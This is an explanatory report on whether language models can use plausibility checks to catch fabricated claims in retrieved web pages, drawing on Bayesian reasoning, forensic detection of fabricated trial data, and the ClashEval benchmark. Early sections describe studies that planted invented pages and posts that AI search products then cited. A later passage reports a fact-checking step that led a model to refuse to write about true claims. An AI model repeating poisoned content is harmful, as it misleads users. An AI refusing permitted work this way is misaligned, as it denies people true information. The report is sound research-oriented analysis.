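# Can language models catch fabricated claims by checking their plausibility against background knowledge?

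## What a plausibility check is and what it can show

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, increasingly answer questions using web pages and other documents found by a search. Some of those documents contain fabricated claims, which are statements their authors made up, not honest mistakes. A plausibility check is a judgment of how likely a statement is to be true, based on general knowledge and made before looking for outside evidence. People do this routinely when they read. Whether a language model can do it usefully depends on how many fabricated claims it catches and how many true statements it rejects.

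Answering with the help of retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe a commercial search product that rewrites the user's question into search queries, fetches candidate pages from the web, and selects among them by ranking. The language model then writes an answer with citations from the passages that remain. This gives the model facts that are newer or more obscure than its training data, but it also makes the answer depend on the quality of the retrieved text. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 37 questions about well-known subjects. With no documents or search (closed-book), the model was right 83.7% of the time. When Fasolino supplied three true but irrelevant passages and the usual instruction to answer only from the context,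 the instruction kept the model from using its background knowledge, and it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

Google handles about 16 billion queries a day, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), and search companies are moving from lists of links to written answers. Fabricated claims get into those answers fairly easily. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) made up 56 claims, such as that small aircraft are always red, published a single web page for each, and asked three chatbots with web search related questions. The invented material appeared in 31% of the responses, and only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited it carried any warning. Liu and colleagues published posts about a concept that did not exist, and 8 of the 10 AI search platforms they monitored cited the posts within seven days.

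### Three grounds for doubt

Suppose a search returns a page about an unfamiliar drug. The page puts the maximum daily dose at 300 mg and describes a trial of 40 patients, 23 men and 19 women.

The dose might clash with background knowledge, which here means whatever a model can state from its training alone. The psychology paper *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* uses "plausibility checking" for the same habit in people, who compare a message with what they already believe and are more likely to reject it the worse it clashes. They can do this without knowing the right answer. Someone who has never heard of the drug may still have a fair idea of the doses at which similar drugs are sold.

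The patient numbers fail for a different reason. Twenty-three and nineteen make 42, so at least one of the page's three figures is wrong, and a reader can see this without any medical knowledge. Much of the forensic work on suspicious trial data relies on finding this kind of internal inconsistency.

Another possibility is that no other source reports the drug. Finding out means looking beyond the page for corroboration, which is support from sources that do not depend on one another. Education researchers call this "lateral reading", a term that *Beyond checking* uses for the search for independent information about a source and its claims. Strictly speaking, a plausibility check does not include this search, but it can give a reason to do one.

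Research on language models classifies conflicts in a similar but not identical way. *Task Matters* (2025) distinguishes between a document that contradicts the model's knowledge, documents that contradict each other, and a model whose answers are inconsistent. That scheme has no obvious place for a page that contradicts itself or for a claim that no source supports or contradicts.

Guerra and colleagues built their test from data voids, their term for topics on which the web holds little or nothing. Their red aircraft at least conflict with common knowledge. Another of their inventions, "algorithmic sanctuary zones", supposedly spaces where sensors and automated decision systems are switched off, does not conflict with anything widely known. A model has not seen the term before, but that is true of any new term. Background knowledge is almost no help here, and a carefully written page will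 be internally consistent. That leaves corroboration, or the lack of it, as the only one of the three grounds with much force.

### Weighing a page against a prior

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between what a reader thought before opening a page and what the reader should think afterwards. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

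odds after reading = prior odds × P(page makes the claim, if it is true) ÷ P(page makes the claim, if it is false)

The prior is the probability of the claim before reading. The fraction on the right measures how much better the page's content fits a world in which the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on miracles applies this form of the rule to testimony. The problem there is similar, since a witness reports something unlikely and the listener has to decide whether the event or a false report is harder to believe.

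In this example, an invented drug has a true maximum dose of 30 mg. The model cannot state that figure but can roughly estimate the range for such drugs. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Figure on the page | Prior | P(page gives it, if true) | P(page gives it, if false) | Probability after reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 mg | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.01 | about 9% |
| 45 mg | 5% | 0.95 | 0.01 | about 83% |
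| 45 mg, from a source of believable inventions | 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 20% |

For 300 mg, the prior odds are 0.001/0.999, or roughly one to a thousand. Multiplying by 0.95/0.01, which is 95, gives odds of about 0.095, or a probability of about 9%. The page raises the figure's probability about ninetyfold, but the figure is still probably wrong. For 45 mg, the prior odds are 0.05/0.95, and the same factor of 95 brings them to five to one, or a probability of 83%. The reasoning is sound in both cases, but the check catches only the absurd figure and passes the believable one, although both are false.

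Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) give a similar real example in *ClashEval*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg. Without a document, the model answered 20 mg. With a page altered to read 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but with a page altered to read 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. The model's own figure was wrong, but close enough to the reference answer to expose the larger error. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, so it cannot show how often this happens.

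The last row of the table depends on who writes the false pages. The value of 0.01 in the fourth column assumes that errors are scattered over many possible figures, so any particular wrong figure is rare. Someone inventing a dose would instead pick a number that looks right, and if such people write enough of the pages, the chance of meeting "45 mg" when it is false might be 0.20. The factor then drops from 95 to 4.75, and the probability after reading to 20%. Researchers who build test sets also make their false claims plausible. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), in its instructions for checking false documents, requires an answer that "sounds credible to a naive reader and is not obviously absurd".

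This extra suspicion also falls on true figures, because most of them are believable too. If the drug's maximum really were 45 mg, an honest page would get the same 20% chance of being true. If people who invent figures avoid absurd ones, an absurd figure also becomes weaker evidence of invention. Lowering the chance that a false page gives 300 mg from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the chance that a page with that figure is true from 9% to about 49%. The real chance of finding 300 mg on a false page is probably not that low, because misprints and misplaced decimal points also produce extreme figures. Still, how suspicious an extreme figure should look depends on how often false pages contain one.

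The three rows are easier to remember as a comparison between the prior and the chance of a false report. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that testimony could establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous still. On one reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this amounts to the same comparison, provided that the event is unlikely and that a true event would almost certainly get reported. The 300 mg figure fails because its prior is lower than the chance of a false report (0.001 against 0.01). The 45 mg figure passes (0.05 against 0.01), but it fails with a practised inventor (0.05 against 0.20).

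In the same formula, each independent source multiplies the odds. If a second, independent page also gave 300 mg, with the same factor of 95, the odds would rise from 0.095 to about nine to one, or 90%. If the second page merely copied the first, the probability would stay at 9%. According to the encyclopedia entry, independence is "an assumption that should not be made casually", and on the web many posts can come from one source. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic, and in 28 minutes the vendor produced 13 posts across five public platforms. A reader who counted those posts as 13 independent sources would wrongly become certain that the topic was real.

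### What a flag is worth

A system that screens every claim it retrieves, rather than a single claim, faces a further problem because fabrications are rare. The detection rate of a check is the share of fabricated claims it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine claims it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all claims that are fabricated.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 retrieved claims are fabricated. A check with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 16 of the 20 fabrications and 49 of the 980 genuine claims. Of those 65 flags, 49 would be wrong, or about three in four. This is Bayes' rule again, with prior odds of 20 to 980 multiplied by a factor of 0.80/0.05.

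Improving the detection rate hardly helps. A check that caught all 20 fabrications would still raise 49 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce these to about 10, and most flags would then be correct. The base rate matters just as much. On a test set in which half of the 1,000 claims are fabricated, the original check would flag 400 fabrications and only 25 genuine claims, so 94% of its flags would be correct even though the check itself is no better. Readers of a benchmark result therefore need to know how many of the test items were fabricated, and separate detection and false-alarm rates are more useful to them than a single accuracy figure.

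A plausibility check against background knowledge will tend to mistakenly flag surprising true claims, such as a new record, a reversed medical guideline, or a discovery. People often search to find exactly this kind of information.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does next. If a flag triggers a second search, 49 unnecessary searches may be acceptable for catching 16 fabrications. If it triggers a refusal, the user loses 49 true facts. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports something close to the second outcome. The study added a fact-checking step before a model wrote articles on request. Unlike a bare plausibility check, this step used retrieved documents. It sharply reduced the number of articles spreading misinformation, but when the retrieved evidence was slightly ambiguous or incomplete, the model flagged true claims as false and refused to write about them.

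### Following the page and ignoring it

When a document contradicts a model's closed-book answer (the one it gives without the document), the model can wrongly follow the document or wrongly keep its own answer. Wu and colleagues call the first error context bias and define it as the probability that the model answers incorrectly with the document when the document is wrong and the closed-book answer was right. They call the second prior bias, the probability that the model answers incorrectly with the document when the document is right and the closed-book answer was wrong. The six models they tested in 2024 showed far more context bias than prior bias.

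People, by contrast, tend to give little weight to what others tell them. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) summarise many experiments in which someone makes an estimate, sees another person's, and may then revise their own. People typically move only 20% to 30% of the way towards the other estimate. The psychologists argue that this caution can be sensible, since other people have their own interests and may be unreliable. But it also leads people to underuse good advice, and they overcome it mainly when they have reason to trust the adviser or hear a convincing argument.

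Detecting a disagreement between a document and the model's own answer does not show which one is wrong. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes compliance, where the document simply overrides a different prior answer, from resolution, where the system detects the difference and decides between the two. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested whether the size of the disagreement could be used to decide between them. They measured how far a document shifted a Llama model's predictions for the first word of its answer. Wrong documents shifted the predictions somewhat more than right ones. But among wrong documents, the average shift was nearly the same when the model's own answer was correct (0.375) as when it was not (0.367), so a large shift did not indicate that the model had a correct answer to fall back on.

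According to their analysis, separate evidence about each source can help when combined with a prior for how often documents are right in that setting. A system that ignores this prior has a fixed score on right documents and a fixed score on wrong ones, so its overall score is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind is. Their benchmark keeps a question fixed, changes only the supplied facts, and scores methods by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a model from the Qwen family, methods that followed the document or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were correct, and between −57 and −74 when the crucial fact was false.

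This is why a test made up only of false documents is a poor one. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can excel at it, with a context bias of zero, by ignoring every document. Pham Van and Tran got a similar result on the ClashEval questions, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. With the Llama model, GenRead, a method that answers from memory, scored −9.5 against −29.1 for their own system, partly because it declined to answer 62% of the questions. On the unaltered documents, GenRead scored 53.9 points lower than their system.

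## How forensic statisticians catch fabricated trial data

Forensic statisticians judge research figures by their plausibility, often using only the published paper. They look for numbers that are impossible or that real measurements would almost never produce. Some of their tests need only arithmetic, while others require knowing what real data usually look like. Their record provides a human standard for comparison when language models assess unfamiliar figures.

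### Checks of pure arithmetic

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced the simplest of these tests. GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. Suppose 20 people answer a question in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and a paper reports their mean answer as 3.47. Multiplying 3.47 by 20 gives a total of 69.4, but the answers must add up to a whole number. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so no set of 20 answers has a mean of 3.47.

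With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a mean typed at random would fail four times in five. With 75 people it would fail only one time in four, but a paper with six such means would still have about an 82% chance of at least one failure. With 100 or more people, the test is useless because practically every two-decimal mean is possible. Averaging several questions into one score has the same effect as adding people, so 25 people answering five questions count as 125. CRAN's *GRIMMER*, a guide to a package for the R programming language, describes an extension of the test to standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread.

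Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. Only 71 had figures they could test, and 36 of those appeared to contain at least one impossible mean. They requested the data for the 21 worst-affected articles and received data, or enough detail to check, for nine. All nine contained errors, but the causes that Brown and Heathers could trace were ordinary mistakes. One author had selected the wrong cells in an Excel formula, several had misreported the number of participants, and others had copied figures wrongly. Anyone who had invented data would probably have supplied nothing, so these nine cases cannot show how often an impossible mean is a sign of fraud.

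Another arithmetic check uses the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Psychology papers usually print it next to a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, a number tied to the sample size. Anyone can recompute the p-value from those two figures. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) did this with a program called statcheck, which converts an article to plain text, finds the results printed in the standard format, recalculates each p-value, and marks the ones that do not match. Statcheck also allows for rounding. A t statistic printed as 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.055, but the unrounded statistic could have been as high as 2.05, which gives p = 0.0498, so statcheck accepts a printed "p < .05".

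The program read more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the articles that reported such tests had at least one mismatch, and one in eight had a mismatch that may have changed the conclusion. Because errors are this common in ordinary papers, a single mismatch is very weak evidence of fabrication. The program also raises false alarms. On 49 articles that researchers had checked by hand, it read about two-thirds of the results and flagged 56 p-values. Eleven of those were correct, because the authors had properly adjusted them for running several tests at once.

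A test result that matches the printed means exactly can also be a warning sign. Statistical software works from the full data, so anyone who recalculates a test from a paper's rounded means usually gets a slightly different answer. Brown and Heathers point out that if the printed means are impossible but reproduce the printed test result exactly, the author may have typed made-up means into an online calculator.

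*Recovering data from summary statistics*, by Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, describes SPRITE, a program that tries to rebuild the data behind a paper. SPRITE starts with a random set of answers that has the published mean. It then repeatedly picks two answers, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, which keeps the mean the same while moving the standard deviation towards the published one. If the standard deviations match, the program has found one set of data that fits the paper, but if run after run fails, there may be none.

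Some contradictions are obvious without the program. A table in a 2003 paper by Wansink, Cheney and Chan lists men's average rating of steak as a comfort food as 3.2 on a scale of 1 to 5, but according to the text, 77% of the men rated it 4 or 5. Even if all of those men had answered 4 and the rest had answered 1, the average would have been about 3.3, so the table and the text cannot both be right.

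### Checks that need knowledge of real data

More often, SPRITE finds data that are possible but odd, and arithmetic cannot show whether they are wrong. Wansink, Just and colleagues reported in 2012 that 45 schoolchildren took an average of 19.4 carrots each at lunch, with a standard deviation of 19.9. SPRITE found no solution unless at least one child took 41 or more carrots, and if the maximum was 41, almost every child had to take either none or 41. Readers doubt this because they have a rough idea of how many carrots a child will put on a plate.

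The authors later issued a long correction. They explained that the carrots were "matchstick carrots", each a quarter of a carrot, so 41 of them come to about ten whole carrots. They also changed every mean in the table and the children's reported age. The journal eventually retracted the paper, citing a problem with its funding attribution. The paper had many faults, but its strangest-looking figure had a partly innocent explanation that the original text left out. Heathers and colleagues warn users of SPRITE not to call a distribution odd from its shape alone. For example, answers to a divisive moral question should cluster at both ends of the scale, so a bell curve would be surprising.

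Other tests detect the habits of people who make up numbers. When a laboratory counts cells, the last digit of a count such as 127 is random, so over many counts each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. A chi-square test measures how far the actual tallies are from the expected ones. For each digit, it squares the difference between the two tallies and divides by the expected tally, then adds up the ten results. A total above about 16.9 would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

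*Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data* (Pitt and Hill, 2013) applied this test to the notebooks of one researcher in a radiation-biology laboratory, and added a second, new test. The researcher counted surviving cell colonies on three dishes at a time and averaged the three counts. Someone who wants a particular average can write it down as one of the counts, then add and subtract roughly equal amounts to get the other two. One of the recorded triples was 93, 100 and 86, which averages 93, the same as the first count.

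Genuine triples also sometimes contain their own rounded average. Using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts, Pitt and Hill calculated that this happens at most 42% of the time, and less than 14% of the time when the expected count is 100. In the suspect notebooks it happened in 690 of 1,343 triples, or 51%. Even at the maximum rate of 42%, the chance of so many is less than three in a trillion. Other investigators' triples contained their average only 19% of the time (109 of 572). This comparison matters as much as the tiny probability because it shows that honest counts from similar experiments fit the model.

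The anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a test for randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive which treatment. Any difference between the groups before treatment starts should therefore be due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely a difference of a given size is. For example, if two groups of 50 patients have ages with a standard deviation of 10 years, the standard error of the difference between their average ages is 10 × √(2/50), or 2 years. The averages would differ by more than 4 years about 5% of the time and by less than 0.1 years about 4% of the time, so one match that close is not unusual. The probability that age, height, weight and blood pressure would all match that closely is about 2.6 in a million, assuming that the four are independent, although height and weight are not entirely so.

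Carlisle's method calculates a p-value for each such variable and combines these into a single p-value for the whole trial. A trial looks suspicious if its groups are too different or too alike. According to Heathers and colleagues, this method was key to confirming fraud by Yoshitaka Fujii, an anaesthetist with more than 180 retracted papers.

In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle screened 5,087 published trials. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that the screen flagged about 1.6% of the trials that journals had not already retracted. Retraction Watch (2017), a website that tracks withdrawn papers, listed 95 papers below a probability cutoff of 1 in 10,000, or 1.9% of all those screened. If all the trials were sound and the statistical model were right, chance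 would produce about one such paper.

That rules out luck for nearly all of the 95, but it does not rule out honest mistakes. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been ‘deliberately falsified’*, Carlisle suggested deliberate falsification as a possible cause for some trials. A mislabelled column can have the same effect. If the table in the 50-patient example gave the standard error of each group's average age (1.4 years) instead of the standard deviation (10 years), an ordinary 2-year gap between the groups would seem to have a probability of less than one in a billion.

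### The audit at *Anaesthesia*

The best evidence on how much these checks miss comes from Carlisle (2020), *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*. Carlisle, an editor of the journal, examined 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. The journal obtained a spreadsheet with every patient's measurements for 153 of them. For the rest, Carlisle had the manuscript with its summary tables, plus any protocols and earlier papers by the same authors.

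| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | False data found | Judged "zombie" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheet of individual patients | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No spreadsheet | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle counted copied tables and figures, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values and wrong calculations as "false data", whatever their cause. He called a trial a "zombie" if it had so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it after publication, because its authors had been either lying or incompetent. Mo and colleagues describe the 26% as trials that "contained fabricated data", which is stronger than Carlisle's wording. Carlisle also calls the classification an opinion, with no fixed threshold.

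At first the journal asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious, which could have inflated the 44%, but probably not by much. Carlisle found false data in 8 of the 16 spreadsheets from that period. From spring 2019 the journal routinely asked for spreadsheets from the countries that submitted the most trials, and the rate in the 137 later spreadsheets was still about 43%. Among Chinese trials, Carlisle found false data in none of the 39 without spreadsheets before the change, and in 22 of the 48 with spreadsheets after it. These countries are not a random sample of the world's trials, and a different auditor might have used a different threshold for calling data false.

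A typical paper gave the averages and standard deviations of five baseline variables, while a typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Carlisle could rarely tell whether a single value was true, even with a spreadsheet, but the larger tables could contain many more patterns. He coloured cells by value, sorted the columns, looked for repeated sequences, and analysed the digits after the decimal point separately. Without a spreadsheet, he could detect only very clumsy fabrication. One of the three zombie trials without a spreadsheet reported 32 rates, such as 26 of 100 patients, and the first number was even every time. If odd and even numbers are equally likely, the chance of that is about one in four billion.

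Carlisle could miss fabricated data even when he had the spreadsheet. In one trial, he overlooked repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. The journal published another trial before asking for its spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. Carlisle found the copied segments only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight, and the whole analysis took more than 24 hours.

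Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked for features that might have identified the bad trials sooner. They studied 209 submissions from the last year or so of the same audit and relied on its verdicts, so their work does not independently confirm them. All 35 trials that would have warranted retraction had patient-level data. These trials came from single hospitals or centres and tended to have fewer authors, but otherwise the researchers could not reliably tell them apart from the rest. A standard rating of trial methods did not help either. It put 34% of the 35 at high risk of bias, against 44% of the trials with milder problems. A likely reason is that many fake studies describe good methods, as the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson said in an interview with Medical Technology.

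### A trial invented by GPT-4

In 2023 the ophthalmologists Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent the results of a trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, the data covered 160 men and 140 women and favoured one of the operations. A real trial with 77 patients found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years.

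*Nature*'s news team asked Wilkinson and a colleague, Zewen Lu, to check whether the data looked authentic. They found that many participants' recorded sex did not match their first name, that patients' vision before surgery did not correlate with their vision afterwards, and that too many of the patients' ages ended in 7 or 8 (*Nature*'s report, reproduced by AIScholar; Medical Device Network).

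None of these faults is arithmetically impossible. To spot them, Wilkinson and Lu needed to know which names usually belong to women, that a patient's eyesight before an operation is normally related to the result, and that real ages don't end in some digits much more often than others. Wilkinson said that the dataset would look real to an untrained eye. Two of the three faults were mismatches between columns that could each look fine alone. Wilkinson had seen the same weakness in datasets from earlier models.

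Better instructions can remove such marks. Wjst, in the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, objected that producing a credible dataset was much more complicated than *Nature* had made it sound. But Wjst later co-authored *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that sufficiently sophisticated custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular task, could fabricate datasets that pass forensic analysis. Mo and colleagues likewise point out that the older tests, GRIM, SPRITE and statcheck, will find nothing if someone invents plausible patients and then calculates the statistics correctly.

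Detection can also improve. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, Bradshaw and Payne (2021) trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to tell real gene measurements from invented ones. They started with 100 real tumour samples, each with values for 17,156 genes, and added 50 fakes at a time. They made the fakes in three ways: picking random numbers within each gene's real range, drawing each gene's value at random from the real samples, and using a statistical program designed to fill in missing data.

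The best classifier was right 98% of the time on the random numbers and 100% on the filled-in data, but only 74% on the fakes assembled from real values. Since two-thirds of the test samples were real, a program that called everything real would have scored 67%. Bradshaw and Payne then replaced the thousands of gene values with 20 numbers, the share of each digit from 0 to 9 in the first and second decimal places. Accuracy on the fakes assembled from real values rose to 99%. The digit shares varied more from sample to sample in real tumours than in the fakes, and the classifiers probably detected this difference.

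These scores come from tests on a single type of data, using only the kinds of fakes the classifiers had trained on. Bradshaw and Payne also wanted to test the classifiers on retracted papers with known fraud, but the data were mostly missing, incomplete or in unusable formats. The classifiers' accuracy on real fraud is therefore unknown.

### Honest numbers that look wrong

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes how GRIM, the simplest test, can lead to false accusations. The test relies on every answer being a whole number, but researchers may record age or pain in decimals. It also requires the right sample size and number of decimal places. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the researchers rounded to one place, but impossible if they meant 3.40 and dropped the zero.

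In a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, Sakaluk treated the attractiveness scores as single ratings and found several of the means impossible. The authors, Wisman and Shrira, replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible. Brown and Heathers had made the same mistake with one article in their own sample, and found out only when they received the data.

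The choice of rounding rule can determine whether a reported mean is flagged. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, two groups of 40 had mean scores of 5.67 and 5.77. Totals of 227 and 231 would give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78. The 2026 paper therefore counts both means as borderline failures. Brown and Heathers, to be cautious, accepted rounding in either direction, so both means pass under their rule. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values. The lenient rule would have missed these two warning signs, but the strict rule will also flag honest authors whose software rounds differently.

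Carlisle's audit contains small inconsistencies of the kind these tests look for. It gives the number of trials with false data as 73 in most places and 74 in one, and the number of zombie trials as 43 and, once, as 44. Nobody would take these slips for fraud, and even far more extreme anomalies can occur without it. The lowest baseline probability Carlisle mentions, below 1 in 10²¹, comes from PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. The journal investigated and retracted the paper, but Carlisle names it as the only case found before the audit in which the authors had not been deceitful.

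Investigators cannot distinguish error from deceit by the numbers alone, so they also draw on what they know about the source. Carlisle was less inclined to trust a trial if its authors had already submitted a zombie trial. This is a reasonable use of a prior, but it can reinforce itself, because a suspicious investigator searches more closely and so finds more false data. Carlisle found false data in 9 of 10 spreadsheets from Egypt and 2 of 11 from Japan, and asks whether personal bias had magnified the difference.

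### Data, a model and a threshold

The audit shows that detection depends heavily on access to the underlying numbers, which outsiders seldom have. Of the 209 manuscripts that Bramley and colleagues reviewed, 175 did not offer patient data and only 6 provided it openly. A language model that reads about a trial on a web page will usually have a summary table at best, so the 2% in Carlisle's table is a better guide to its situation than the 44%.

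Investigators also need a model of what genuine data would look like. Randomisation provides one for patients' characteristics before treatment (the baseline data), and Pitt and Hill had both a theory of random counts and other researchers' notebooks. There is no comparable model for a trial's outcome, which is what most readers want to know about, because nobody knows in advance how well a new drug works. Carlisle notes that baseline data are the only part of a randomised trial with a known prior distribution.

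Finally, investigators have to decide how unlikely a figure must be before they treat it as suspicious. *The New England Journal of Medicine* investigated trials with a baseline p-value below 0.01. In Carlisle's audit, 25 of the 526 trials met that criterion, including 12 of the 73 with false data. That is a detection rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of about 3% (13 of 453), and about half of the flags were right. Both rates are uncertain, because low p-values had prompted most of the early requests for spreadsheets, which inflates the detection rate, and some of the 13 apparent false alarms may have been false trials that Carlisle missed. A cutoff of 1 in 10,000, as in the list of 95 papers, would have raised fewer false alarms but would probably have caught fewer than those 12 false trials.

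## ClashEval: false figures from slight to absurd

Forensic statisticians can often calculate how rarely honest data would produce a given pattern, but a language model that reads a drug dose on a web page has only a rough idea of what the dose should be. In 2024, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University built the ClashEval benchmark to test how well that rough idea protects a model against false claims. They took real web pages, changed one fact by a little or a lot, and recorded whether a model repeated the false version or kept its own answer.

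### How the researchers made the false pages

ClashEval reports 1,294 questions, but its totals for the six subjects add up to 1,278. GPT-4 wrote the questions from real pages. The researchers then replaced the correct answer in the passage with a false one.

| Subject | Source | False answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug doses | UpToDate, a reference site for doctors | True figure multiplied by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10 |
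| Olympic records | Wikipedia | The same ten multiples |
| Figures in the news | Associated Press, March 2024 | The same ten multiples |
| Years | Wikipedia | Up to 100 years earlier or later |
| Names of people | Wikipedia | A slight, significant or comical variant |
| Cities | Wikipedia | A slight, significant or comical variant |

Bob Green might become Rob Greene in the slight variant, Bilgorn Grevalle in the significant one, and Blob Lawnface in the comical one. Miami might become, in the same order, Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

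Each model answered first without a passage, then with the original passage, and then with each altered one. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small model Mistral 7B in the first version of the paper, *How faithful are RAG models?* The final version compares six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.

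GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a passage and 94.1% with the original, true passage. The gain was larger on the news questions, from 8.8% to 97.1%, probably because the stories were newer than its training data.

### How often the false page won

On questions it had answered correctly by itself, GPT-4o followed the false page 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. The two models had almost the same closed-book accuracy (46.7% and 46.3%), so the gap probably reflects how they used their knowledge more than how much they had.

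The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus, half the figures above. It does not explain the halving, which holds for all six models. Prior bias is halved in the same way. GPT-4o kept its own wrong answer 4.1% of the time when the page was right, but the paper lists its prior bias as 2.1%.

The smaller figures are evidently shares of a pool with two equal halves. In one half only the model's answer was right, and in the other only the page was. In a pool of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o would follow the false page on 304 of the 500 in the first half, which is 60.8% of that half but 30.4% of the pool. The larger percentage measures how often a false page overrides a correct answer.

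| Model | Followed a false page, own answer right | Kept a wrong answer, page right | Accuracy on the whole pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% | 53.9% |

If refusing to follow the page counts as catching a fabrication, GPT-4o caught 39% of them and Claude Opus caught 69%. These rates cover only questions the models could already answer. GPT-4o could not correctly answer the other 53% of questions on its own, and people are more likely to search for things of that kind.

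GPT-4o seems to have been better at accepting true passages than at rejecting false ones. When given the original passage, it answered wrongly 5.9% of the time, and some of those errors must have been misreadings, so it can't have wrongly rejected many true passages. Its error rate with a correct passage was highest for drug doses, at 13.7%.

### Does a larger error protect the model?

Language models can use plausibility to catch false figures to some extent. In all six subjects, GPT-4 accepted altered answers less often the further they were from its own answers. The final paper reports the same trend for the later models, and at a given distance Claude Opus accepted false answers 30% less often than GPT-4o. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which proposes a system that lets a person settle conflicts between sources, cites ClashEval as evidence that subtle changes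 mislead models far more reliably than implausible ones.

GPT-4 was also less likely to follow the page when it was more confident in its closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that answer. Averaged over the six subjects, GPT-4 followed the page about 9 percentage points less often at 90% confidence than at 50%. The difference was about 18 points for years but only 4 for news, a subject on which its closed-book answers were seldom correct.

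For the three numerical subjects, the researchers measured distance as a ratio, so a tenth of a figure and ten times the figure count as equally far away. This is a crude measure of implausibility, because a doctor might well double a dose, while a 20% improvement on an Olympic sprint record is not believable.

On the olanzapine question, the model's own answer was 20 mg. It accepted a page with 45 mg but rejected pages with 3 mg, 12 mg and 300 mg, even though 12 mg is closer to 20 mg than 45 mg is, in both ratio and difference. This may be because the question asks for a maximum. Someone who believes that patients take 20 mg a day can rule out a maximum of 12 mg, but not one of 45 mg.

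The model detected three of the four false doses in this row, but it never gave the correct dose of 30 mg. Each time it rejected a false dose, it went back to 20 mg.

Another question was when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives. The correct year was 1976, and the model's own answer was 1975. When the page gave a false year, the model accepted 1965 but rejected 1899 and 2053. When the page gave 1987, the model answered 1977, which matched neither the page nor its own answer.

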